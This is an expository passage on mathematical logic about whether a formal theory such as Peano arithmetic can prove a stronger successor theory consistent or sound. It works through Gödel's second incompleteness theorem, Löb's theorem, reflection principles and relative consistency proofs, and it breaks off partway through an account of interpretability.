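# Can a system replace its own logic with a stronger one and guarantee that the new logic is still truthful?

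## What does it mean for a change of logic to preserve truth?

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a text is a proof. Mathematicians sometimes replace a theory with a stronger one by adding an axiom, permitting a new kind of inference, or moving to a richer language or a different logic. Call the old theory T, its replacement U, and the change an upgrade. U is stronger than T if it proves everything T proves and at least one sentence that T does not. The upgrade preserves truth if U proves only true sentences, assuming that T does.

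The question of what T can guarantee about U goes back to the early 1920s, when the mathematician David Hilbert proposed writing all of mathematics, including infinite sets, as one formal theory, then using elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols to prove that the theory never leads to a contradiction (Hetzl, 2026, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems that ruined this plan, and in 1933 Alfred Tarski published a theorem about truth that is an obstacle to anything more ambitious.

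### Theories and proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., and the usual example of T. Its vocabulary has a sign for zero, a sign S for "the successor of" (the next number), signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical signs. Its basic axioms are that zero is not a successor, that numbers with the same successor are equal, that x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), and two similar equations for multiplication. PA also has the induction scheme, which supplies one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that one can check mechanically whether a given sentence is one of them.

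A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". For example, we can prove in PA that no number is its own successor. Zero is not its own successor, because it is not the successor of any number. If x differs from its successor Sx, then Sx differs from SSx, because numbers with equal successors are equal. By induction, every number differs from its successor.

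The proof that no number is its own successor requires induction. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has the basic axioms and one more (every number except zero is a successor), but no induction. In *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, Heck (2022) adds one extra object to the natural numbers, Augustus Caesar, who is his own successor. With suitable tables for addition and multiplication, every axiom of Q holds in this structure. Adding "some number is its own successor" to Q as an axiom therefore produces no contradiction, although the axiom is false of the ordinary numbers.

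### How arithmetic can express provability

PA's language can refer only to numbers, not to sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every string of symbols its own number. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the sign 0 the code 1 and the sign = the code 5, so the sentence 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. A number has only one prime factorisation, so anyone can recover the sentence from 2430. Proofs are lists of sentences, so they get codes the same way, with the sentences' codes as exponents. A list whose only line is 0 = 0 has the code 2²⁴³⁰.

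This coding turns facts about symbols into facts about numbers. The variables have the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n codes a variable" becomes the arithmetical statement "n is 2 to the power 12 + 2y, for some y". The same idea works for proofs, though the details take more work. A computer can check whether a list of sentences is a proof, and every relation that a computer can check can be expressed by an arithmetical formula that is true of exactly the numbers standing in that relation. So there is a formula Prf_T(y, x) that holds when y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x. Adding "there is a y such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate, Prov_T(x). If ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ, then Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when T proves φ.

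### Consistent, sound, and in between

A theory is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, a theory that proves both σ and ¬σ proves every sentence τ, because σ → (¬σ → τ) is a tautology. Consistency is therefore equivalent to not proving 0 = 1, so PA's language can express the consistency of T in one sentence, ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝), or Con(T) for short.

A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, which for arithmetic means sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. (Logicians also use "sound" for a different property, that of a system of inference rules that proves only logically valid sentences.) Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. Consistency does not imply soundness, since Q remains consistent when we add the false axiom that some number is its own successor. Soundness is much harder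 to handle formally because it depends on what the theorems are about, whereas consistency can be defined without interpreting any symbols.

Some useful properties fall between the two and require truth only for sentences of a certain form. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically for each number, without an open-ended search. Examples are "x + y = y + x for all x and y", "this program never halts", and Con(T), which is true when every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, which has the form "some number has property P". Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is an example.

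If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually finds a number that makes it true, and even Q can then prove the sentence, as Heck shows. The same kind of search finds a counterexample to any false Π1 sentence. If a Π1 sentence is true, however, the search never ends, so it never confirms the sentence.

### Two limits: Gödel's second theorem and Tarski's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about Con(T). Suppose that T is consistent, that a computer can recognise its axioms, and that it contains enough arithmetic to deal with codes (PA has more than enough). Suppose too that its provability predicate meets three conditions, which Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated and Martin Löb later streamlined:

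1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).
2. T proves Prov_T(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜ψ⌝)).
3. T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

Then T does not prove Con(T).

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* begins the proof with the diagonal lemma, a result about self-reference that supplies a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝). If T proved G, then by condition 1 it would also prove Prov_T(⌜G⌝), hence ¬G, and it would be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G, which is half of Gödel's first theorem. This reasoning is elementary, and conditions 1 to 3 are what one needs to carry it out inside T. T therefore proves Con(T) → ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝), and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do.

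T's inability to prove its own consistency is a problem for Hilbert's plan to establish the consistency of strong theories from a small part of mathematics, because no part of T can prove what T cannot. A proof of T's consistency within T would have given little reason to trust T anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The theorem depends on how one formalizes "consistent", as Salehi (2017) also notes in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*. Some artificial provability formulas violate the conditions and yield a provable "consistency" sentence, and the theorem does not apply to some very weak theories.

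Con(T) excludes only one theorem, 0 = 1. To express that everything T proves is true, one would like a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. If it did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). Since True(⌜L⌝) would also be equivalent to L, L would be equivalent to its own negation. For the same reason, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of its own language, whatever formula one picks for True. The same construction with Prov_T in place of True produces G without contradiction. Provability in T never coincides with arithmetical truth, because arithmetic can define the first but not the second.

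Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though, where complexity is the number of times a sentence's quantifiers switch between blocks of "for all" and blocks of "there is". For each fixed limit on that number, Hetzl constructs a formula that picks out the true sentences within the limit, but no single formula covers all the limits.

Logicians therefore express the soundness of T by a list of sentences. The local reflection principle for T consists of all sentences

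Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ,

one for each sentence φ. The uniform reflection principle covers formulas with a variable,

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)),

where the dot means that the numeral for x goes into the formula. The distinction matters because a theory can prove every instance of a generalisation and still miss the generalisation: Q proves 0 + n = n for each particular n, but not that 0 + x = x for all x.

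The instance of local reflection for 0 = 1 yields Con(T), so T does not prove all of its own reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves only the trivial instances, those where it already proves φ. In *The Reduction Property Revisited*, Pona and Joosten (2019) remark that it is odd that reflection does not follow from the axioms of T, since anyone who commits to those axioms seems to be committed to reflection as well.

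### Three kinds of upgrade

The simplest upgrade adds an axiom, or a scheme of axioms, to the old system T, as in the step from PA to PA + Con(PA). If T is sound and everything added is true, the new system U is also sound, because classical logic never leads from truths to a falsehood.

A new rule of inference preserves truth if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Similar rules and axioms can differ considerably in strength, as an example from Pona and Joosten shows. Suppose we add to T the rule "from Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), infer φ", for sentences φ. This yields nothing new as long as T proves no false Σ1 sentence, because if T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), then a proof of φ in T really exists, and φ was already a theorem. The axiom Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ is stronger, since it can be used when Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is only assumed, not proved. The rule also becomes stronger if φ may contain a variable,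 so that it leads from "for every x, T proves φ(x)" to "for every x, φ(x)". It is then as strong as the whole uniform reflection principle.

The third kind of upgrade changes the language or the logic itself. For example, U may have terms for sets or a truth predicate as a new basic symbol. If U keeps the old vocabulary and only adds to it, U is easy to compare with T. Otherwise, the comparison requires a translation, called an interpretation. An interpretation of one theory in another assigns a formula of the second theory to each basic symbol of the first and specifies which objects represent the first theory's objects. It must turn every theorem of the first theory into a theorem of the second. Hetzl's example interprets arithmetic in set theory by translating zero as the empty set and the successor of x as x ∪ {x}.

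An interpretation of a theory U in a theory T preserves consistency, because it would translate any contradiction in U into a contradiction in T. It need not preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a simple theory of ancestors that has an interpretation in arithmetic, although ancestors are not numbers.

A new vocabulary also makes it harder to say what "true" means. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that standard set theory leaves undecided. According to the same encyclopedia entry, there is no indication whether it is true, false or without a truth value. So the clearest test of a richer U is what it proves about the natural numbers.

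A change of logic may also change what follows from a contradiction. Classical logic allows any sentence to be derived from a contradiction, an inference that paraconsistent logics block. Heck notes that in paraconsistent logics one has to distinguish an inconsistent theory, which proves some contradiction, from a trivial one, which proves every sentence.

### What one might want guaranteed

Any guarantee involves two theories, the one used to carry out the proof and the one the proof is about. Salehi, following the philosopher Michael Detlefsen, keeps these roles apart because a demand that is reasonable for the first theory may be unreasonable for the second. In an upgrade, T is the first theory and U is the second. The table lists the possible guarantees from weakest to strongest. Σ1-soundness, also called 1-consistency, falls between the last two standard demands.

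| Guarantee about U | What it requires | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relative consistency | If T is consistent, so is U | T is consistent and U proves a contradiction |
| Consistency | U proves no contradiction | A proof of 0 = 1 in U |
| Π1-soundness | Every Π1 sentence that U proves is true | U proves that every number has P, and some number lacks it |
| Σ1-soundness | Every Σ1 sentence that U proves is true | U proves that some number has P, and no number has it |
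| Soundness | Every arithmetical sentence that U proves is true | One false arithmetical theorem, of any form |

The order holds for classical theories that contain Q, and for these theories the second and third rows are equivalent. Suppose U proves a false Π1 sentence. The sentence's negation is a true Σ1 sentence, so Q proves it. Since U contains Q, U proves the negation too and is inconsistent. Every Π1 sentence that a consistent U proves is therefore true, although by Gödel's first theorem U does not prove all the true ones. This argument requires U to be classical and to contain Q, so it can fail after a change to a weaker arithmetic or a non-classical logic.

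The fourth row is a real step up because of how it can fail. A contradiction in U and a counterexample to a Π1 theorem are both finite objects that somebody might find. But if U proves that some number has P, and none does, then checking numbers one by one will never expose the error, because failing to find such a number so far doesn't rule out finding one later.

Conservativity is separate from the properties listed above because it compares U with T, not with the facts. U is conservative over T if it proves no sentence in T's language that T does not already prove, so even a true new theorem in that language breaks conservativity. A conservative U proves nothing false in T's language if T is sound, but it keeps any false theorems T has. If PA is consistent, PA + Con(PA) is not conservative over PA, because it proves Con(PA), which is true but not provable in PA. Anyone who wants U to prove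 more about numbers than T does therefore needs a U that is not conservative over T.

Partial versions of conservativity forbid new theorems only of a given form. For example, Pona and Joosten explain that certain reflection axioms are stronger than the matching reflection rules but still conservative over them for a large class of formulas.

A "safe" upgrade can mean one that keeps the theory consistent, or one that keeps it sound, so that everything it proves is true. The two are easy to confuse because every sound theory is consistent, and for Π1 sentences consistency is enough to guarantee truth. But suppose we add the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so the new theory is also consistent, even though its new axiom is false. Salehi derives the formal version of Gödel's theorem, in which T itself proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove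 Con(T). PA therefore proves that the new theory is consistent if PA is.

So the upgrade has a relative consistency proof in the old theory, even though its new axiom is false. The new theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code such a proof. Gödel called this ω-inconsistency. An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, so testing the new theory only for contradictions would never reveal the problem.

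## Can a system prove that a stronger successor is truthful?

The best certificate T could give a successor U would be a proof that whatever U proves is so. No single arithmetical sentence expresses this, for the same reason that none expresses T's own soundness, so the certificate has to be a list. Let us say that T certifies U if T proves

Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ

for every sentence φ of T's language.

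### A certified successor proves nothing new

Suppose T certifies U and U proves φ. Then some number n codes a proof of φ in U. A computer can check this, and even Q can reproduce the calculation, so T proves Prf_U(n, ⌜φ⌝). T therefore proves Prov_U(⌜φ⌝), the statement that some number codes such a proof. The certificate includes Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ, so T proves φ.

T therefore already proves every theorem of U in the old language, so U is no stronger than T on T's subject matter. This argument is hard to evade because it uses no self-referential sentence and does not assume that T or U is consistent. It applies to new rules and logics as well as new axioms, provided that a computer can check U's proofs.

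The argument also applies to individual sentences. If T proves Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ only for sentences φ of a certain form, then U has no theorems of that form that T doesn't already prove. Among U's theorems, T fails to prove this implication for exactly the new ones, which are what make the upgrade worth having.

### Löb's theorem: T does not certify even a copy of itself

So far, T might still certify a theory with the same theorems as its own, such as an exact copy. Löb's theorem, which rules this out, began with a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent in T to its own unprovability, and a consistent T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability.

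Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T proves Henkin's sentence H. This follows from a general theorem that, for any sentence A, if T proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A, then T proves A. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with H, and the referee suggested the general statement.

The proof resembles a paradox that Löb describes at the end of the paper. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If B is true, A is true." Suppose B is true. Then A is true, by what B states. We have shown that if B is true, A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A can be any sentence, every sentence is true by this reasoning.

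Arithmetic cannot define "true", but it can define "provable in T". The reasoning still works when "provable" replaces "true", except for the step from "A is provable" to A. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem, that T proves "if A is provable, then A", justifies that step.

Here □φ stands for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), and we assume that T proves □A → A. The proof in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* has twelve lines, and each is a theorem of T. Conditions 1 to 3 are the provability conditions already used for Gödel's second theorem.

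| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence S |
| 2 | S → (□S → A) | One half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | Condition 1: T proves that its theorems are provable |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | Condition 2: provability carries over from an implication and its premise to its conclusion |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Condition 2 again, applied inside line 4 |
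| 6 | □S → □□S | Condition 3: if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable |
| 7 | □S → □A | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 9 | □S → A | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 11 | □S | Condition 1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | A | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 show, without using the assumption, that a proof of S can be turned into a proof of A. A proof of S gives a proof of □S → A, which is equivalent to S, and by condition 3 it also gives a proof of □S. Together these give a proof of A. Line 8 uses the assumption to replace "A is provable" with A. This makes S a theorem, so everything that was conditional on S's provability now holds unconditionally.

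Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. Löb's theorem applies to every sentence that T does not prove. For example, if PA leaves a conjecture undecided, it also does not prove the statement "if PA proves this conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

The twelve-line proof works whenever the box stands for a predicate that meets the three conditions, so replacing "provable" with some other mark of reliability doesn't help. If T proved that every sentence satisfying such a predicate holds, T would prove every sentence. The textbook derives Tarski's theorem this way, since a truth predicate for T would meet all three conditions.

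T itself proves a formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that for theories like PA, this principle, together with conditions 1 and 2 and propositional logic, yields all the general laws of provability that the theory proves. Löb's theorem also has a counterpart in programming, where proofs can be treated as programs. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, a language in which every program halts cannot contain an interpreter for itself if the theorem holds for that language.

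### Asking only for consistency

A consistent T also cannot prove the weaker claim Con(U) if U includes T, as a stronger successor does. If T proved Con(U), U would prove it too, because U proves everything T proves. By Gödel's theorem, U would then be inconsistent. Some number would code a proof of 0 = 1 in U, and T would prove this by calculation, contradicting its own theorem Con(U).

That leaves theories U that lack some of T's theorems but prove others that T does not. T can prove some of these theories consistent, but whenever T proves Con(U), it already proves every Π1 theorem of U. This lemma holds for any classical U that contains Q and any T that contains PA, though much less than PA is enough. *Hilbert and conservativeness* (Koskensilta, 2005) states it in discussing how Hilbert knew that a consistency proof for infinitary mathematics would make its elementary consequences safe.

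For the proof, let π be a Π1 theorem of U, so π has the form "every number has property P".

1. Since U proves π, T proves Prov_U(⌜π⌝), by checking the proof.
2. If π is false, ¬π is a true Σ1 sentence, so Q proves it, and so does U. This property of Q is called Σ1-completeness, and the reasoning behind it is elementary enough to formalise in PA, so T proves ¬π → Prov_U(⌜¬π⌝).
3. Proofs of π and ¬π combine into a proof of 0 = 1. From steps 1 and 2, T therefore proves ¬π → ¬Con(U).
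4. T proves Con(U), so T proves π.

The proof in T uses only the general fact that if some number lacked P, U would prove that it lacks P. It does not require finding such a number.

The lemma is the first in a series. A theory is n-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true Π_n sentence, meaning one with n alternating blocks of quantifiers that begins with "for all". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, record that n-consistency is equivalent to the truth of all the theory's Π_(n+1) theorems, and that even a weak arithmetic proves the equivalence. So if T proves that U is 1-consistent, T already proves every Π2 theorem of U. "This program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, so U can prove it of a given program only if T can. The stronger the consistency guarantee T proves for U, the larger the class of sentences in which U proves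 nothing new.

The University of Birmingham's *Hilbert's Programme* presents Hilbert's plan, in modern terms, as a ladder in which elementary finitary mathematics proves the consistency of a richer theory T₁, which proves the consistency of a still richer T₂, and so on. Each consistency statement is Π1, so if a consistent theory proves it, it is true. But a consistent theory cannot prove the consistency of a richer theory that includes it, so the plan fails at the first step.

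### An example: PA and PA + Con(PA)

If PA is sound, then Con(PA) is true, so the stronger theory PA⁺ = PA + Con(PA) is also sound. Replacing PA with PA⁺ therefore preserves truth.

The new axiom, Con(PA), prevents PA from certifying PA⁺. PA⁺ proves Con(PA) in one line, and PA can verify that proof. If PA also proved "if PA⁺ proves Con(PA), then Con(PA)", it would prove Con(PA), contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA does not prove Con(PA⁺) either, because PA⁺ includes PA. It doesn't even prove Con(PA) → Con(PA⁺), since PA⁺ would then prove its own consistency. By contrast, PA does prove that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is added instead.

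In the other direction, PA⁺ proves Con(PA), and by the reasoning of the lemma it also proves that every Π1 theorem of PA is true. Yet PA⁺ does not certify PA in full. Consider the instance for the sentence ¬Con(PA):

Prov_PA(⌜¬Con(PA)⌝) → ¬Con(PA).

If PA⁺ proved the instance "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)", it could use its axiom Con(PA) to prove that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). This is equivalent to the consistency of PA⁺, which PA⁺ does not prove. So PA⁺ does not prove that PA is truthful, even though it has an axiom stating that PA is consistent.

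PA⁺ also proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, even though it refutes ¬Con(PA). This does not contradict the lemma, because ¬Con(PA) is Σ1, not Π1. Adding this false axiom to PA yields no new Π1 theorems. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) attributes the general result, for a theory T and ¬Con(T), to Georg Kreisel.

### Circles and chains of theories

Two theories can prove each other consistent only if both are inconsistent, even when neither includes the other. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). Since Con(T) is a Π1 sentence that U proves, by the lemma, T also proves Con(T). T is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same argument with T and U exchanged shows that U is inconsistent too.

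Łełyk and Walsh explain that adding more theories to the circle makes no difference. Suppose T₀ proves Con(T₁), T₁ proves Con(T₂), and T₂ proves Con(T₀). Since T₁ proves Con(T₂) and T₂ proves Con(T₀), the lemma implies that T₁ proves Con(T₀). Since T₀ proves Con(T₁), applying the lemma again shows that T₀ proves Con(T₀).

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay found an infinite computable sequence of sound extensions of PA in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Each theory also proves every Π1 theorem of the next, but the next theory does not prove its own consistency. A system that kept replacing itself in this way would therefore lose at least one Π1 theorem at every step.

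Albert Visser constructed a more extreme case, in which each theory proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next. In the version Łełyk and Walsh give, T_n is a weak arithmetic plus uniform reflection for T_(n+1), unless one of the numbers 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF, in which case T_n is just the weak arithmetic. If ZF is consistent, this exception never occurs and the sequence never ends.

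T₀ is consistent, provided that ZF is. If ZF is inconsistent, the line stops after finitely many steps, so T₀ is the weak arithmetic with reflection added finitely many times, which ZF proves to be consistent. ZF therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove this by calculation and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZF cannot do.

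Visser's theories are consistent but not 1-consistent, so they prove false Σ1 sentences. A complete certificate from a theory that proves falsehoods is therefore no evidence of truth.

Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh showed that there is no infinite computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and uniform reflection implies 2-consistency, so a computable sequence of sound theories must be finite if each theory proves uniform reflection for the next. For sequences that no computer can generate, Łełyk and Walsh found that whether such a sequence can be infinite depends on how one describes it in arithmetic.

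### What the proofs assume

These results rest on four assumptions, and proposals for getting round the limit usually deny one of them.

- T contains enough arithmetic. Q is enough to check a particular proof, and so enough for the argument that certified successors prove nothing new. Gödel's theorem, Löb's theorem and the Π1 lemma also need T to prove general facts about all proofs, which PA does and Q does not.
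- The provability predicate meets conditions 1 to 3. A formula can pick out exactly the theorems of T and still violate the second or third.
- A computer can recognise the axioms and check the proofs.
- The logic is classical. The Π1 lemma uses the classical rule that a contradiction implies 0 = 1. Löb's theorem needs less, because its proof is all about "if ... then". Löb remarks that his paradox does without the word "not", which makes it a test for systems that have no negation.

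The second assumption is stronger than it needs to be. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025) treats Gödel's theorem as a family of theorems, one for each way of expressing consistency. Consistency can be expressed by saying that some formula is unprovable, that no formula is provable along with its negation, or that 0 = 1 is unprovable. These statements are equivalent for ordinary provability, but they can fail to be equivalent for an unusual provability predicate, and conditions that make one of them unprovable may not be enough to make another unprovable.

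For the version with 0 = 1, Kurahashi replaces condition 2 with two weaker requirements. First, if T proves two sentences equivalent, it must prove that one is provable exactly when the other is. Second, T must prove that if two sentences are provable, so is their conjunction. Together with condition 3, these requirements make the consistency sentence unprovable, and Kurahashi shows that the new set of conditions is strictly weaker than the old. A predicate that escapes the limit must therefore fail at least one of these basic conditions.

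### How far the limit extends

The third assumption is that the axioms are computable. Nobody could use a theory whose axioms no computer can recognise, but dropping the assumption shows what the limit depends on. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem for Definable Theories* (2016) considers extensions of PA whose axioms are definable in arithmetic but may not be computable. If the definition is a Σ_(n+1) formula and all the theory's Σ_n theorems are true, then the theory does not prove that they are. Gödel's theorem is the case n = 0.

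The two levels must match. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* reports counterexamples when soundness is required only one level lower. For instance, some consistent extension of PA whose axioms are defined by a Σ2 formula proves its own consistency.

*On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) describes an example, essentially due to Niebergall, that also breaks the ban on circles. Let I be PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas. Theory A is I plus every true Π1 sentence. Theory B is I plus one axiom stating that all of A's Π1 theorems are true. Both theories are sound. The statement that all of B's Π1 theorems are true is a true Π1 sentence, so it is an axiom of A. Each theory therefore proves that the other's Π1 theorems are true. The sentences that A and B both prove form a third theory, which proves that its own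 Π1 theorems are true.

The usual refutation of a circle fails here because B does not prove that A has the axiom about B. To prove that, B would have to prove that the axiom is true, and so prove its own consistency. This failure cannot occur when the axioms are computable, because any theory containing Q can then check by calculation that another theory has a given axiom.

The same dependence on definitions appears in second-order arithmetic, whose language refers to sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence begins with "for every set of numbers" and a Σ¹₁ sentence with "there is a set of numbers", and the rest of the sentence can quantify only over numbers. In *A Classification of Incompleteness Statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2024) consider statements of the form "no sufficiently strong, X-sound theory whose axioms are defined by a Y formula proves its own Z-soundness", where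 X, Y and Z can each be Σ¹₁ or Π¹₁. Of the eight possible statements, only the two in which X and Z are the same and Y is different are true.

One of the two true cases can be proved without self-reference or diagonalisation, by studying certain orderings that the theory can describe. So not all limits of this kind depend on sentences like the S in Löb's proof, which may look like a trick.

Four of the six counterexamples start with a sound theory U and define a theory T whose axioms are "the axioms of U, provided that U is Z-sound". Since U is in fact sound, T has exactly the same axioms as U. But T can prove its own Z-soundness by cases, without proving which case holds. If U is Z-sound, T has the same axioms and is therefore Z-sound too. If U is not Z-sound, T has no axioms beyond pure logic, so everything it proves is true and T is still Z-sound.

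Asking for a model instead of a consistency proof does not help either. An ω-model is a model of second-order arithmetic whose numbers are the ordinary natural numbers, so a theory that has one proves only true arithmetical sentences. Suzuki and Yokoyama give a new proof of a theorem of John Steel about theories T that contain a modest amount of second-order arithmetic and have Π¹₁-definable axioms. If T has an ω-model that a set of numbers can code, then so does T plus the statement that T has no such model, and therefore T does not prove that it has one.

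Towsner and Walsh also show that self-certification by an unusual definition has a drawback. Suppose a strong enough theory uses such a definition to prove its own soundness in one of the two cases where the limit normally applies, such as when the theory is unsound. Then, for at least one of its theorems, the theory also proves that the definition does not count that theorem as an axiom. If we add that theorem to the definition, the theory's theorems stay the same, but it now proves that the theory defined this way is unsound.

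## Is a proof that the new system is consistent enough?

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any theory U containing it is consistent. But it can sometimes prove that U is consistent if PA is, written Con(PA) → Con(U). Such a proof is called a relative consistency proof. It seems reasonable to require one for an upgrade, since it shows that the change introduces no contradiction unless PA already had one.

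A relative consistency proof is a poor guide to truth, though. Let PA⁺ be PA + Con(PA) and PA⁻ be PA + ¬Con(PA). Suppose PA is sound. Then PA⁺ is also sound, but PA⁻ has a false axiom. Yet PA proves that PA⁻ is consistent if PA is, and does not prove the same about PA⁺.

### The false theory passes

Let □φ again stand for "PA proves φ" and ⊥ for 0 = 1, so that Con(PA) is ¬□⊥. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a five-line proof for PA⁻ that uses the formal version of Löb's theorem.

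| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥) | Propositional logic |
| 2 | □(¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥)) | Condition 1 |
| 3 | □¬□⊥ → □(□⊥ → ⊥) | Condition 2 |
| 4 | □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ | Löb's theorem, formalised |
| 5 | □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | Lines 3 and 4 |

By line 5, if PA proves Con(PA), then PA is inconsistent. If PA⁻ is inconsistent, then PA derives a contradiction from ¬Con(PA), so PA proves Con(PA) and is therefore inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves Con(PA) → Con(PA⁻).

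PA⁻ is a strange theory to accept, because it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts, when the program in fact runs forever. Since PA⁻ contains PA, it also proves its own inconsistency. A sound theory only fails to prove its own reflection principle, but PA⁻ refutes an instance of it by proving both "PA⁻ proves 0 = 1" and "0 ≠ 1".

Banning successors that prove their own inconsistency does not repair the test. The ban excludes PA⁻ but allows PA + ¬Con(PA⁺), whose new axiom is also false if PA is sound. PA⁻ proves ¬Con(PA⁺) because any inconsistency in PA is also an inconsistency in the larger theory PA⁺. Every theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA⁺) is therefore a theorem of PA⁻, so the relative consistency proof for PA⁻ also covers PA + ¬Con(PA⁺).

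PA + ¬Con(PA⁺) does not prove its own inconsistency either. If it did, it would also prove ¬Con(PA), by the relative consistency proof. PA would then prove ¬Con(PA⁺) → ¬Con(PA). Since ¬Con(PA⁺) is equivalent to "PA proves ¬Con(PA)", PA would prove ¬Con(PA) by Löb's theorem. If PA is sound, it does not prove this.

### The true theory fails

PA does not prove that if PA is consistent, then PA⁺ is too. If it did, PA⁺ could use its axiom Con(PA) to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA⁺ is consistent. The same argument applies to every successor that contains PA and proves Con(PA), so PA can prove relative consistency only for successors that, like PA, cannot prove Con(PA).

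Meadows (2025) explains in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* that the result depends on which theory carries out the proof. ZFC, the standard axiomatic set theory, proves that the natural numbers form a structure in which all the axioms of PA⁺ are true. It therefore proves Con(PA⁺) outright, along with every conditional that has Con(PA⁺) as its conclusion. If ZFC can construct such a structure for each of two theories, it trivially proves that each is consistent if the other is. A system that has to approve its own successor cannot move to a stronger background theory in this way. ZFC is in the same position when it is the system being upgraded. Meadows notes that ZFC proves that ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent if ZFC is, but does not prove the same for ZFC + Con(ZFC).

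### Translating one theory into another

Perhaps the new system should have a closer connection to the old one than relative consistency. The obvious candidate is an interpretation of U in T. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (Joosten 2016) uses a translation that leaves "and", "or" and "not" as they are and turns "for all x" into "for all x such that δ(x)", where the formula δ(x) picks out the objects U is meant to be about. T only has to prove the translated axioms of U, because we can then translate any proof in U step by step into a proof in T.

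In 1960 Solomon Feferman published work showing that PA interprets PA⁻. Joosten's account of the ideas involved can be arranged in four steps:

1. *Every Π1 theorem of PA⁻ is a theorem of PA.* Suppose PA⁻ proves a Π1 sentence π, so that PA proves ¬Con(PA) → π. Now reason in PA, and assume that PA proves π. If π were false, PA would also prove the true Σ1 sentence ¬π and so be inconsistent. But then π would be true, by the implication ¬Con(PA) → π. So PA proves □π → π, and by Löb's theorem it proves π.
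2. *PA proves each finite part of PA⁻ consistent.* PA⁻ does this for its own finite parts, as does every theory obtained by adding finitely many axioms to PA. These consistency statements are Π1, so by step 1 PA proves them too.
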